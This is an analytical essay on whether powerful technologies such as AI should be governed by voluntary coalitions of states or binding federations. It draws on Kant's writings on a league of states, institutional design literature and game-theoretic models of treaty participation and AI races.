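# Voluntary Coalitions and Binding Federations in the International Governance of Powerful Technology

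## What separates a coalition of states from a federation

States that want to govern a powerful technology together can cooperate for as long as each of them wishes, as in most international organisations. Or they can form a common government with its own powers and give up the right to leave, roughly as the American states did under the Constitution of 1787. Governments faced this choice over atomic energy after 1945, and it has arisen again in plans for governing artificial intelligence (AI).

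The German philosopher Immanuel Kant gave the classic statement of the contrast in the part of his *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that deals with law, translated into English as *Kant's Philosophy of Law*. He proposed a permanent congress, open to any neighbouring state, in which states would settle their disputes by something like a lawsuit instead of by war. *Kant's 'Bund'* (Katz, 2018) quotes a newer translation, which calls the congress a "voluntary coalition of different states which can be dissolved at any time". Kant contrasted it with the union of the American states, which he took to be indissoluble because it rests on a political constitution. That inference is hasty, since the American Constitution has no clause on leaving and Americans fought a civil war over whether a state could. Kant's precedent for the congress was the assembly of the States-General at The Hague, where European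 courts and small republics brought their complaints against one another in the first half of the eighteenth century. After the practice lapsed, he complained, the law of nations survived only in books.

The translation of Kant that Katz uses applies the word "federation" to two kinds of union. Kant calls for a "federation" that a state may renounce at any time, but a few pages later he insists that the congress is not a "federation" like the American one. The German word *Bund* can refer to a union whether or not it can enforce its laws. Modern usage mostly reserves "federation" for the American kind of union. "Voluntary coalition" is a good name for Kant's congress because it rests on continuing consent and its members may leave or dissolve it.

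### Five questions

Kant distinguishes his congress from the American union by whether the union can end, but the two also differed in several other ways. Five questions separate these differences, and they can be asked of any body that states have set up.

- Whom do its rules bind? Some rules oblige only governments. Others reach citizens and firms directly. If a rule against some dangerous line of research obliges only states, a laboratory breaks no rule until its own government passes a law.
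- Who decides? Every member may hold a veto, or a majority may outvote the rest, or the members may hand the decision to officials who answer to none of them singly.
- Who enforces? It may be a court with officers behind it, or the other members by way of sanctions, or nobody.
- Who may leave? A member may be free to go at once, or after a notice period (the time between its announcement and the end of its obligations), or only if the others agree.
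- How do the rules change? Some unions need every member's signature for an amendment. Others can amend over the objection of a minority, which then has to live with a rule it voted against.

The political scientists Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal divide the subject similarly in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, which compares institutions by their membership rules, the scope of issues they cover, how far they centralise tasks, who controls them, and how flexible their arrangements are. They chose these five features because negotiators fight over them and researchers can measure them. Their list has no separate entry for withdrawal. That is reasonable for a trade or postal agreement, since a state that leaves mostly hurts itself, but less so where a state might leave in order to build what the agreement forbids.

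### From declaration to federation

The answers to the five questions put the common forms of union on a rough scale. The loosest is the joint declaration, in which states announce together what they intend but take on no legal duty. A treaty organisation is founded on a legally binding treaty and usually has a council and a secretariat, but the member governments make the main decisions and carry them out themselves. A confederation is a standing union with shared institutions, often for defence and foreign affairs, that acts through the member governments and leaves the member states sovereign. A supranational union can make decisions that bind its members, and often the people and firms within them, without asking for each member's consent every time.

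At the tight end is the federation. Its constitution gives the common government its own powers over members and citizens alike, and neither the centre nor any one member can alter that division alone. A binding federation, in the strict sense, also gives its members no unilateral right to leave. One familiar case can stand for each form:

| Form and example | Whom its rules bind | Who decides | Who enforces | Who may leave | How the rules change |
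| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint declaration: Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Nobody in law | All signers, by consensus | Nobody | Any state, at any time | A new declaration |
| Treaty organisation: NATO | Member states | All members, by consensus | The members themselves | Any member, a year after notice | A new agreement that all members ratify |
| Confederation: United States under the Articles of Confederation, 1781–89 | The states | A congress with one vote per state | The state governments | On paper, no state | Congress and every state legislature agree |
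| Supranational union: European Union | Member states, persons and firms | Governments and an elected parliament, often by majority | The Commission and the courts, with national authorities | Any member, normally within two years of notice | All members ratify a treaty change |
| Federation: United States since 1789 | States and citizens | An elected congress and president | Federal courts and officers | No state on its own | Normally two-thirds of Congress and three-quarters of the states agree |

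Forms between a coalition and a federation are hard to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003) gives six typical marks of a confederation. Members may legally exit, the centre has only the authority that members delegate to it, members can veto many decisions, those decisions do not bind citizens directly, the centre has no taxes or elections of its own, and members do not cede authority permanently. An actual confederation need not show all six. The encyclopedia counts the European Union as a confederation with several federal elements. *Join, or Die* (Heidemann and Stoppenbrink, 2016) reports that Germany's constitutional court has used a separate word, *Staatenverbund*, meaning an association of sovereign states. The label is still disputed because the Union has direct authority over individuals, much like a federation, but allows its members to leave, much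 like a treaty organisation.

### The answers vary separately

The five answers don't fit on a single scale, because a union can be more binding in one respect and less binding in another. The Articles of Confederation called the American union "perpetual", but its congress could not act on a single citizen without the help of a state government. European Union law binds firms and individuals directly, yet Britain left in 2020. On paper, then, the much weaker union was the harder one to leave. Today's permanent American union also has more changeable rules in one respect, since a constitutional amendment can bind all fifty states even if twelve vote against it, while a single member can block a change to the European treaties.

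Data on a larger set of bodies support the point for two of the dimensions. *Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) scored 72 international organisations, as they stood in 2010, on "pooling" and "delegation". Pooling is how far members give up the national veto and decide jointly, which means a government can be outvoted. Delegation is how far members hand authority to an independent body such as a secretariat, whose officials can pursue their own agenda. The correlation between the two scores was 0.02, so there was almost no linear relation between them.

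Individual organisations make the number easier to believe. The International Maritime Organization, which sets safety and pollution rules for shipping, decides by simple majority in its assembly and council, and is in the top tenth of the sample for pooling. Since 1972 it has also routinely presumed that a member has ratified a new rule unless the member objects within a set time. Yet its staff of about 300 does little beyond secretarial work. The Andean Community, a common market in South America, does the reverse. Its secretariat drafts legislation and can take member states to a court, but the governments have kept the veto. The South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation scores zero on both measures, and NATO, despite its influence, also scores zero on pooling.

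Hooghe and Marks also found that organisations with many members tend to have more pooling and more delegation, while those with a broad range of tasks have more delegation but less pooling. If that holds for new bodies, governments would give up the veto most readily in a large organisation with one narrow task. The scores describe formal rules in a single year, though, and do not cover the right to leave.

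The most useful legal scheme, from *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), separates obligation (whether a rule is legally binding), precision (whether it states clearly what to do) and delegation (whether third parties may interpret and apply it). The Helsinki Final Act, a Cold War accord on security and cooperation in Europe, was fairly precise but explicitly not binding. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was binding, but most of its commitments were too general to require much. The 1987 Montreal Protocol was both binding and precise but delegated little authority. States almost never give a court strong powers over rules that have no legal force, but most other combinations occur.

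### Binding, voluntary and permanent

A legally binding treaty need not be permanent. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which Abbott and colleagues discuss, is legally binding and quite precise, and it has no end date. But a party may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. A treaty binds a state only while that state is a party, and how long it must remain one is a separate question.

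A rule can also be binding without being enforced. Abbott and colleagues count a state as legally bound when others can judge its conduct by the rules and procedures of international law. They do not require a sovereign who compels obedience, and note that virtually no international institution would pass that test. A state can therefore break a binding rule and face only protests from the other parties. Unlike a state that ignores a nonbinding declaration, it has still broken the law.

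People also tend to use "voluntary" as if it meant "non-binding", which causes much confusion. Someone who voluntarily signs a five-year lease still owes the rent. With states, "voluntary" may describe how a member joins or whether it can leave, and a state can join freely without being free to leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes federations that grew out of unitary states, such as Belgium and Spain, from those formed by separate units coming together, such as the United States, Canada, Switzerland and Australia. Units of the second kind mostly joined by agreement. The French constitutional scholar Olivier Beaud makes free agreement part of the definition of a federation, a strict standard that Belgium would presumably not meet.

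A federation can be as voluntary as any treaty when it begins, but its members do not get to choose again later. In Kant's congress, states join freely, and Kant wrote that an alliance of this kind must be renewed from time to time. On Kleingeld's reading in *Approaching Perpetual Peace*, entry is free out of respect for a people that already makes its own laws. When a government today calls a scheme "voluntary", it could mean that no state has to join, that members may leave, or that the rules have no legal force. The first is true of nearly every union that states negotiate, so it does little to distinguish one scheme from another.

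### What makes a technology transformative

For many technologies, a voluntary coalition is enough. Where states mainly need a common standard, each has a reason to follow it as long as it expects the others to. A country that ran its telephone network on its own standard, for example, would cut itself off from other countries' networks. Abbott and colleagues note that precise rules sometimes work in such cases without legal force.

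The choice between a coalition and a federation gets difficult when a technology gives whoever leads a large advantage over everyone else, causes harm across borders, changes quickly, and has some effects that may be hard to reverse. "Transformative" here describes a technology with all four features.

Each feature of powerful technology creates a different problem for an agreement between states. A large advantage for the leader tempts members to leave and makes each worry that another will leave first. Because harm can cross borders, an agreement may not protect its members from what non-members do. Rapid change makes precise rules obsolete. The ozone treaties moved from general language to detailed limits in two years, which is fast for diplomacy but slow for a technology whose leading products are out of date within months. If an effect cannot be undone, penalties after the fact come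 too late, and a three-month notice period may be ample or useless, depending on what a state can build in that time.

Few technologies have all four. The chemicals that thin the ozone layer did damage across borders, and the layer takes decades to recover, but no country could have dominated the others by making more of these chemicals. Success in controlling them is therefore weak evidence about technologies that could give a country such dominance. Nuclear weapons come much closer. For four years only the United States had them, their fallout crosses borders, the first hydrogen bombs came within a decade of the first atomic bombs, and a nuclear war cannot be undone.

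Whether a coalition is enough to govern AI depends on which systems one has in mind. Frontier AI means the most capable systems at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all economically useful human mental work, and superintelligence is AI that is far better than humans at all of that work. Frontier AI already changes fast, and people can misuse it across borders. People disagree about how much a lead in AI is worth and whether the leader could make it last. Someone who expects a short and modest lead has little reason to want more than a coalition, but a three-month exit clause will alarm anyone who expects the first superintelligence to settle the balance of power permanently.

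## Kant's case for a league that states may leave, and his critics

In a 1784 essay, "Idea for a Universal History", Kant argued for a federation strong enough to enforce its own laws, and he only later came to think that states should be free to leave their union. People without a government live in what philosophers call a state of nature, with no common law and no judge, so each has to defend his own rights. Kant thought that states stood in the same position towards one another and should escape it the same way, by submitting to common laws and an authority that enforces them. Even the smallest state could then rely on the federation's "united power". An earlier French writer, the Abbé de Saint-Pierre, had proposed a plan for Europe's Christian rulers that included a permanent senate, a court of arbitration and a common military force, as Kleingeld (2006) recounts in *Kant's Theory of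 Peace*.

By 1793 Kant had begun to hedge. In *Theory and Practice* he still called for "enforceable public laws to which each state must submit", which *The Law of Nations and the Problem of Supranational Coercion in Kant* treats as unequivocal. But the same essay contains an alternative, which Fang (2024) quotes at length in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*. If a single world commonwealth would endanger freedom even more than war does, by leading to "the most fearful despotism", states should form a looser federation under a law of nations that they have agreed on.

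In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant still held that, according to reason, states can leave their lawless condition only by forming a "state of peoples" with binding public laws, which would grow to include the whole world. Since states do not want this, he now recommended a "negative surrogate", a lasting and expanding league that would work to prevent war without ruling its members. He admitted that war might break out anyway. In 1797 he added that the league must have no sovereign and that its members may dissolve it at any time. He wrote that lasting peace would require a universal union resembling a state, but that such a union would be too large to govern, so states could approach perpetual peace without ever fully reaching it.

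So Kant kept the ideal of an enforceable world federation but changed his mind about how to pursue it. Kleingeld suggests that events in France may have influenced him. In the early 1790s the new French republic invaded other countries to free their peoples from their rulers, but most of those peoples did not regard the invasions as liberation. This is a guess about his motives, but it fits the argument he then made.

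### Why nobody may force a state to join

People in a state of nature may, on Kant's view, force one another into a common legal order. He denied that states may do the same. His stated reason takes up one cryptic sentence, in which he wrote that states already have a lawful constitution and have therefore "outgrown" this kind of coercion. Kleingeld fills in the steps roughly as follows:

1. People in a state of nature have no law at all, and any legal order, even a despotic one, is better than none. That is why they may compel one another to enter one.
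2. A state already has a legal order inside its borders.
3. To force the state into a larger one would impose other people's idea of justice on its citizens, and might destroy rights that they already enjoy.
4. So no state, or group of states, has a right to force another into a common state.

The third step works well for a republic, which for Kant meant a state with representative government and an executive separate from the legislature, but less well for a tyranny, whose subjects might gain a great deal from forced entry. Kleingeld answers with the analogy of a government that dissolves an abused spouse's marriage and then imposes a new marriage to someone it considers just. The victim's wish to be rid of the abuser does not give anyone else the right to choose a replacement. Similarly, a people may want its despot gone without wanting to join a particular federation on that federation's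 terms.

The analogy is an argument against rescuers who arrive with a constitution already written. It doesn't show that a despot's refusal to join counts as the people's refusal, since nobody has asked the people. Kant's rule protects despotic states and states that represent their citizens equally, but the reason for the rule is much stronger in the second case.

Most critics reply that the analogy between people and states holds. If people must leave the state of nature under coercive law, then so must states, and Kant should have said so. But few of these critics apply the analogy fully. Kleingeld points out that most of them let states join and secede as they please, which Kant never allowed people in a state of nature to do. The philosopher Thomas Carson is more consistent. In a 1988 essay, he argued that it would be enough for the great powers, or the nuclear powers, to agree on a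 world state and "compel other nations to join". The states with the most weapons would then write the constitution for everyone else, and Kleingeld takes this as a good reason to reject the strict analogy.

*International Right and Kant's World-Federation* takes another difference between states and individuals from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes observed that kings are always armed against one another but still protect their subjects' work, so anarchy among states causes less misery than anarchy among people. This argument depends on how destructive wars are, and Kant could not rely on it much because he expected wars to become so ruinous that self-interest alone would push states towards peace.

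### What it matters that states are unwilling

Kant argues that reason requires a world republic, but that states do not want one and so should form a league as a substitute. Many readers have found this surprising. He had devoted much of *Theory and Practice* to attacking the view that a principle can be right in theory but useless in practice, and here he seems to lower the requirement because governments dislike it.

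On Kleingeld's reading, the world republic remains Kant's goal. But if nobody may force states to join it, it cannot legitimately be created while they are unwilling, though they can build a league in the meantime. Kant wrote that states do not want a world republic, but not that they never will. On this view, the league is a voluntary step towards a federation, which states must also enter freely.

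*International Right and Kant's World-Federation* rejects this reading and holds that Kant gave up the world state for good. It interprets his phrase about what peoples want as meaning what they could reasonably will, and argues that no one could reasonably will a state so likely to become despotic. This interpretation is ingenious but hard to reconcile with the text. Kant attributed the refusal to the states' own conception of international right. In a footnote to the same passage, he suggested that after a war a nation might hold a day of repentance for the "great sin" of refusing a legal constitution among states. He would hardly have suggested this if he thought the refusal was reasonable.

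Caranti's *The Kantian Federation* falls somewhere between the two. Caranti agrees that Kant never stopped believing that only a coercive world republic could guarantee peace, and that he kept hoping states might freely choose one. But Caranti argues that Kant had moral reasons to prefer the league, because a world republic would merge all states into one, and states have a moral standing that rests on their citizens' freedom. The dispute with Kleingeld is partly about emphasis and partly about whether a federation's members could remain states at all.

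### Size, despotism and anarchy

The best-known argument against a world state is Kant's claim that laws lose their force as a government extends its borders. He argued that a world government would therefore decline into a "soulless despotism", destroy the seeds of good, and finally collapse into anarchy. He concluded that separate states, even at constant risk of war with each other, are better than one power that has outgrown and absorbed the rest.

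The first premise is a factual claim, and Kant offered little support for it beyond a remark in 1793 that large states had turned despotic more than once. His 1797 version is more about weakness than oppression. It argues that a union covering vast regions could not protect its distant members, and that several such unions would go to war with one another. Some commentators answer that modern technology has removed the problem of distance. This is a fair reply to the worry about protection, but it does much less to relieve the worry about despotism because, as Fang notes, rulers have more motive and more resources than private citizens to use new technology.

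Scholars also disagree about what Kant opposed. According to Kleingeld, his target was a "universal monarchy", an empire in which one state has absorbed the others, and he had no such objection to a federation that states join freely. Fang replies that how a state began does not determine how it is governed. Kant conceded that civil society usually began in violence, yet he expected existing states to reform. In Fang's view, Kant feared any supreme power over the whole world, whatever its origin or constitution.

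Kleingeld's reading better fits the wording of 1795, where Kant describes one power overgrowing the rest. But Fang explains how the decay would happen, which Kant's own argument does not. Kant expected governments to improve because educated citizens criticise them in public, partly from love of honour and partly from self-interest. Citizens of a world state would find its business remote from their lives and would lose interest. Competition with foreign rivals also gives rulers a reason to leave people free enough to trade and prosper, and so to educate themselves. The rulers of a world state would have no foreign rivals and so would lack that reason.

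Fang cites research that links larger communities to lower political participation. This is only modest evidence about a world federation, which could leave most decisions to its members. The loss of outside rivals is more troubling, because no division of powers inside the federation would bring them back. Nobody can test this part of the argument directly, since no government has ever ruled the world.

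### Whether sovereignty can be divided

Kant also objected to a state of peoples on what appear to be purely logical grounds. Every state has someone who makes the laws and a people who obey them, so many peoples in one state would be a single people. Because the law of nations concerns many peoples in separate states, Kant saw a contradiction in basing it on a state that would merge them.

The usual answer is that sovereignty can be divided. A state could hand over its dealings with other states, above all the power to make war, and keep control of its internal affairs. It would still have a legislature and a people of its own. Critics have attributed Kant's failure to consider this to a prejudice, inherited from Hobbes, that sovereign power cannot be divided.

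Kleingeld thinks the critics have misidentified the contradiction Kant saw. On her reading, he pointed out that a single world state would leave no separate states for a law of nations to govern, not that the idea of a state of states was incoherent. She adds that if Kant had opposed all transfers of sovereignty, he ought to have criticised the American federation, which he did not do.

Caranti argues that Kant did see that states could give up some powers and keep others. But Kant also saw, on this view, that a state cannot share control over the use of force against outsiders and remain sovereign, and that is the power that matters for a theory of peace. This is right, because a member that may not defend itself depends on the centre for its safety, whatever other powers its constitution reserves to it. But its citizens would still make most of the laws they live under, so they would not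 necessarily lose the freedom to govern themselves, which was the reason for caring about sovereignty. Divided sovereignty therefore answers the charge that a federation must fuse its members into one people, but it does not settle how members could resist a centre that abused its army.

### Can a league last without legal force?

In 1800 the writer Friedrich Gentz objected that states will honour a free treaty only as long as no signatory has both the will and the power to break it, so the treaty keeps the peace only where there would have been peace without it. Critics have repeated this objection ever since. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas developed it in a 1995 essay. He argued that Kant was inconsistent in wanting a permanent league whose members all stayed sovereign, because without a legal obligation only each government's good will holds the league together. Habermas wanted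 the United Nations to become a cosmopolitan democracy with stronger coercive powers.

Part of this depends on what "permanent" means. A choir can last for a century although no singer is obliged to turn up, and a league may endure in the same way, but Kant cannot guarantee that it will. This matters because he also asked states to abolish their standing armies over time. He allowed citizens to train periodically for defence, so no country would be helpless. Still, a government that has disbanded its professional army has more to lose when a neighbour leaves the league than one that has only sent a delegate to a congress.

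Kleingeld concedes that a league cannot guarantee peace but argues that it still makes a difference. It gives states a permanent place to bring complaints and find neutral arbitrators, which they would otherwise have to arrange in the middle of a crisis. She is right that a fair test would count the wars a league prevented or shortened as well as those it failed to stop, although wars that never happened are hard to count. Her larger claim, that a league can lead to a federation, requires more than successful mediation. Peace must free states to improve their own constitutions, better-governed states must come to agree on principles, and that agreement must make them willing to accept common laws. Kant once guessed that this would take thousands of years, and Kleingeld acknowledges that he left no way of telling when states would be ready.

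A different defence is that a league can make law without enforcing it. *International Right and Kant's World-Federation* reads Kant's league as having a legislature and a court but no executive. The league's rules settle what each state is entitled to, so a government can no longer pass off its own interests as justice. Such a league would be useful, and the idea fits the ordinary legal view that a rule can bind without anyone to enforce it. But this is a doubtful reading of Kant, because he described a state that relies on the league while acknowledging no superior legislative authority.

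The American philosopher John Rawls thought the right kind of members could do without enforcement. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he described a society of free and independent peoples who cooperate through confederations with no world government, and said he was following Kant's lead. He expected well-governed peoples to have no reason to fight one another, and to grow attached to rules they had first accepted out of self-interest. He has some support from the political scientist Michael Doyle, who found that democracies had not gone to war with one another over two centuries. But Kleingeld notes that democracies are no less warlike than other states towards non-democracies, so the finding is little reassurance while the world contains both.

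She also objects to Rawls on Kantian grounds. Kant held that even good-natured people who love justice need a state, presumably because they can sincerely disagree about what justice requires. The same should be true of well-governed peoples. Some of their disputes will have no settlement unless Rawls's confederation may issue binding and enforceable rulings, but a confederation with that power has started to become a federation. Rawls also relied on Kant's warning about despotism, which Kleingeld reads as applying only to a world empire. Fang's reading would let Rawls keep that argument.

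Habermas later moved some way towards Rawls. By 2001 he thought a world state was impossible, because political union requires a shared identity that humanity as a whole cannot have. He proposed instead a network of national and international bodies that would regulate global matters without a central government. Kleingeld thinks Habermas ruled out a world state too early, since nobody knows what the world's peoples might come to want.

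### Consent to join and consent to stay

The argument from lawful constitutions gives a strong reason not to force a self-governing people into a union, but it does not explain why a people that joined freely and later regretted it should be released. Kant based the right to leave on the league's lack of a sovereign, which means that nobody in it has the authority to stop a member from leaving. That reason would no longer apply if states freely agreed to create a sovereign.

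Kant's theory of citizenship doesn't supply a replacement. He held that citizens may emigrate because a state does not own them. They could sell their land and keep the money, but they couldn't take the land with them, as a seceding state does. A citizen of a world federation would also have no foreign country to emigrate to.

Another question is whose consent counts. Caranti doubts that states could dissolve themselves into a larger union without violating the basic rights of citizens who opposed it. Applied strictly, this objection would rule out almost any constitutional change, since some citizens will always object. Kleingeld proposes that global institutions should gain new powers only through fully democratic procedures. This standard is workable, but it covers how a people may join, not whether their vote can bind later generations.

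Free consent also doesn't guarantee that a union will work. A league that every member joined freely may still fall apart when membership becomes burdensome, and a federation formed the same way may turn despotic. Kant had little evidence about either outcome. His precedent for a league, the assembly at The Hague, had lapsed, and he did not ask why its members had stopped using it.

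## Joining: why wide agreements are often shallow

Whenever a union of states asks its members to bear a real burden, each state has a reason to stay out and let the others bear it. A state that does so is a free rider, benefiting from the others' restraint without sharing the burden. Nobody can force a state to join a voluntary coalition, so economists look for self-enforcing agreements, which each member finds worth keeping even though no higher authority compels it. The usual test is that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* extends this test from pollution to epidemics.

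### Why only a few states sign

In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), the economist Scott Barrett worked out how many states can pass this test together. In the simplest version of his model, N identical states each decide whether to restrain themselves, for instance by giving up a polluting industry. Restraint costs a state c and gives every state, itself included, a benefit b. The interesting case is b < c < Nb. No state then restrains itself alone, since c is larger than b, but every state would be better off if all of them did, since c is smaller than Nb.

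States first choose whether to sign. The signers then do whatever is best for them as a group, and Barrett assumes they keep their word. If k states sign and restrain themselves, each gets kb − c, so they will restrain themselves only if kb exceeds c. The stable coalition has k members, where k is the smallest whole number for which this is true.

Suppose there are 20 states, with b = 1 and c = 3.5:

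| States that restrain themselves | Each of them gets | Each outsider gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 19 | 15.5 | 19 |
| 20 | 16.5 | – |

Four states sign and gain 0.5 each, while the sixteen outsiders get 4 each. If one of the four left, the other three would lose by carrying on, so they would stop, and the state that left would get nothing. The four would continue whether or not a fifth state joined, so that state gets 4 by staying out and would get only 1.5 by joining. The treaty therefore produces a total gain of 66, compared with 330 under full cooperation.

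All twenty states could instead sign and threaten to abandon restraint for good if anyone left. Game theorists have shown that such threats can sustain cooperation among any number of players if they meet repeatedly and care enough about the future. Barrett objects that governments can renegotiate. If one state left, the other nineteen would still get 15.5 each by continuing their restraint, and nothing by carrying out the threat. A state thinking of leaving knows this. When Barrett allowed only threats that the punishers would want to carry out, the largest group that could sustain full cooperation in an example like this one was again four.

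In the model, large agreements are possible only when they achieve little. If c rises to 19.5, all twenty states sign, because the treaty would leave its members worse off than no treaty if even one state stayed out. But each state gains only 0.5 from signing.

The number four is only illustrative, because real states differ in size and can restrain themselves partially. The model also doesn't predict which states will sign. If they decide in turn, the first sixteen refuse and leave the restraint to the last four, so every government has a reason to announce early that it isn't interested. The argument about threats is more robust because it assumes only that governments are free to reconsider.

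### Good compliance with undemanding treaties

States keep most of the treaties they sign. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes inferred from this that enforcement matters little. They argued that international law has a strong norm of compliance, and that a state that falls short usually needs clearer rules or practical help. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agreed that compliance is high but thought this was often because treaties require little more than states would have done anyway.

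Downs and his colleagues were describing agreements that lack depth. An agreement's depth is how far it makes its members depart from what they would have done without it. Barrett's model shows how a treaty can have wide participation and no depth. If a small safety measure costs a state 0.8 and gives every state a benefit of 1, each state would adopt it even without a treaty. A treaty that required only this measure could attract all twenty states and achieve perfect compliance without changing what any of them did.

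Chayes and Chayes responded to demands for stronger enforcement by arguing that the authority to impose sanctions is "rarely granted by treaty, rarely used when granted", and likely to be ineffective (quoted in Barrett). This is a fair point against relying on sanctions, but it doesn't answer the criticism that treaties are often shallow. A demanding treaty and an empty one can have the same compliance record, so telling them apart requires an estimate of what the members would have done without the treaty.

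Barrett assumes that Chayes and Chayes's main claim is correct. Every signer in his model complies, but still only four states sign. The norm that states should keep their treaties does not oblige them to join any. So even if Chayes and Chayes are right about compliance, a coalition needs some way to make staying out less attractive.

### When one violator can undo everyone's restraint

In Barrett's model, each state that joins makes things somewhat better for everyone, but this isn't true of every danger. If one laboratory released an engineered virus that spread worldwide, the other countries' restraint would have achieved very little. Economists call this a weakest-link problem because the outcome depends on whoever contributes least. In such cases, four signers out of twenty might secure almost none of the possible gain, instead of a fifth of it.

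If all countries facing such a problem have the same interests, they need only assurance about one another, because none gains by slacking when all the others comply. Smallpox eradication succeeded under roughly these conditions. But Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *The Corona-Pandemic*, warn that assurance is hard to obtain even in a laboratory. In the experiments they describe, each player picks a number from 1 to 7, and earnings depend on that number and on the lowest number anyone picks. Everyone earns 130 if all choose 7, and 70 if all choose 1. A player who chooses 7 while someone else chooses 1 earns only 10. Nobody has a motive to cheat, yet after repeated rounds the average choice falls below 2.

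A little doubt about the others is enough to explain this. If the others will choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 is better only when the chance that all of them choose 7 is above one half. One partner who is 90 percent reliable easily meets that standard, but with seven such partners the chance that all of them choose 7 is 48 percent. With nineteen partners, each would have to be more than 96 percent reliable. A weakest-link agreement needs every relevant state, but each additional state makes it harder for the rest to feel safe.

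All this assumes that a violator gains nothing. A country had no obvious gain from keeping smallpox in circulation, but one that secretly kept nuclear weapons after everyone else had disarmed could dominate the rest. In such a case, a state may want to cheat even when it is certain that the others will comply. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. When assurance that others will comply is enough, they call it a coordination game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Inspections may be enough in a coordination game, but in a prisoner's dilemma they help only if states caught cheating are penalized.

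### Which problem AI poses

People who think an AI race is unstoppable usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. The commentator Hunter Ash, quoted at length in the 2026 essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, holds that the winner takes all and that a treaty would be nearly impossible to enforce. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that this reasoning is self-defeating. A state would race to superintelligence only if it expected a decisive military advantage, but a system that powerful would also be the most dangerous one to lose control of, and rivals might go to war to stop a state from building it. Each state would therefore rather hold back, as long as the others did too.

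In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reduce the disagreement to one inequality. Let A be the value to a country of reaching AGI first, B the value of coming second, x the chance that a careful country beats one that rushes, and H the harm that a rushed AGI does to both. A country gains by rushing against a careful rival if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than H. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, the left side is 24, so each country rushes whatever the other does if H is below 24. If H is above 24, each prefers to be careful when the other is careful, but still rushes if the other does.

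Two other models estimate how bad a catastrophe would have to be. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* treats a pause as giving up the prize. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent risk is then enough to make mutual restraint stable. If the two are equally large, the risk must be 50 percent. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume a 15 percent risk from racing, and their model lets a state that pauses win safely later. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, their formulas give three results:

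- Both race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause.
- Above about 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other races.

At the same 15 percent risk, the essay's formula gives a first cutoff of about 5.7 instead of 1.6. The whole difference comes from whether a pause forfeits the prize or only delays it. A treaty that promises its members a share in the technology later should therefore be much easier to join than a permanent ban.

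So the dispute is more about values and probabilities that nobody can measure well than about game theory. The models of Abraham and Roussel also give both governments the same estimate of the danger, which is a strong assumption. A government that thinks catastrophe is unlikely may race even if it trusts its rival, and a worried rival that knows this has little reason to wait. Katzke and Futerman illustrate how fragile restraint is. In their example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own system but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it does not, so it goes ahead.

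The threat of later punishment may deter cheating less than it does in other negotiations. Abraham and colleagues note that the arrival of AGI could leave no later round in which to punish a cheat. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that can speed up or slow down at any moment, and they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. When the risk of disaster is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate risk, racing and restraint are both stable, and at high risk only restraint is. But if each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay, cheating becomes more attractive, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

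An agreement should also be easier to reach while only a few states can build the most powerful systems. In Barrett's model, two states can always sustain full cooperation, and Roussel and colleagues expect additional competitors to make a pause harder.

### Raising participation without a federation

Many treaties take effect only after a minimum number of states have ratified them. In the example with twenty states, a clause requiring all twenty would make every signature decisive only if one refusal would really end the agreement. If nineteen had ratified, they would do better to drop the clause and go ahead. Barrett points out that most treaties end up with more members than their clauses require, which suggests that the clauses rarely deter free riders. The clauses are more useful when states need only assurance that others will join, because a government can ratify without the risk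 of being bound alone.

Members can also pay others to join. In the example, a fifth state's restraint would be worth 1 to each of the four members, or 4 in total, and that state would lose 2.5 by joining, so the members could cover its loss and still gain. But once there are five members, any of the four that paid could leave and get 4, because the rest would still find it worthwhile to continue. Payment arrangements among identical states therefore tend to break down unless the payers can commit to staying.

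Payments work better when states differ. In a weakest-link problem, the state that cares least sets the standard for everyone, so the others have good reason to help it do more. *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2020) found that agreements between unequal states fail without transfers, but that inequality can help when there are transfers. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has a fund that helps developing countries pay for the switch to other chemicals.

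The Montreal Protocol is better known for its trade measures. It restricts trade in ozone-depleting substances between members and non-members, so a country that stays out loses suppliers and customers. The restrictions also discourage companies from moving production to countries outside the treaty. Barrett credits the threat of these restrictions with deterring free riders, and contrasts the treaty with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which had no similar measures. Nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol. But free riding was unusually easy to deter in this case, because the benefits of a ban were so large relative to its cost that, Barrett found, every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country acted.

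A penalty on outsiders can persuade them to join even if it is much smaller than the total gain from cooperation. When nineteen of the twenty states have joined, the last receives a payoff of 19 if it stays out and 16.5 if it joins, so any penalty above 2.5 will bring it in. Attracting the early members is harder because the penalty depends on how many states impose it. Suppose each member's trade barrier lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.2. Twelve members can impose a loss of only 2.4, so the next state still gains more in the short run by staying out. Thirteen members can impose a loss of 2.6, which gives all the others reason to join. A minimum-membership clause set at thirteen could help the treaty reach this threshold.

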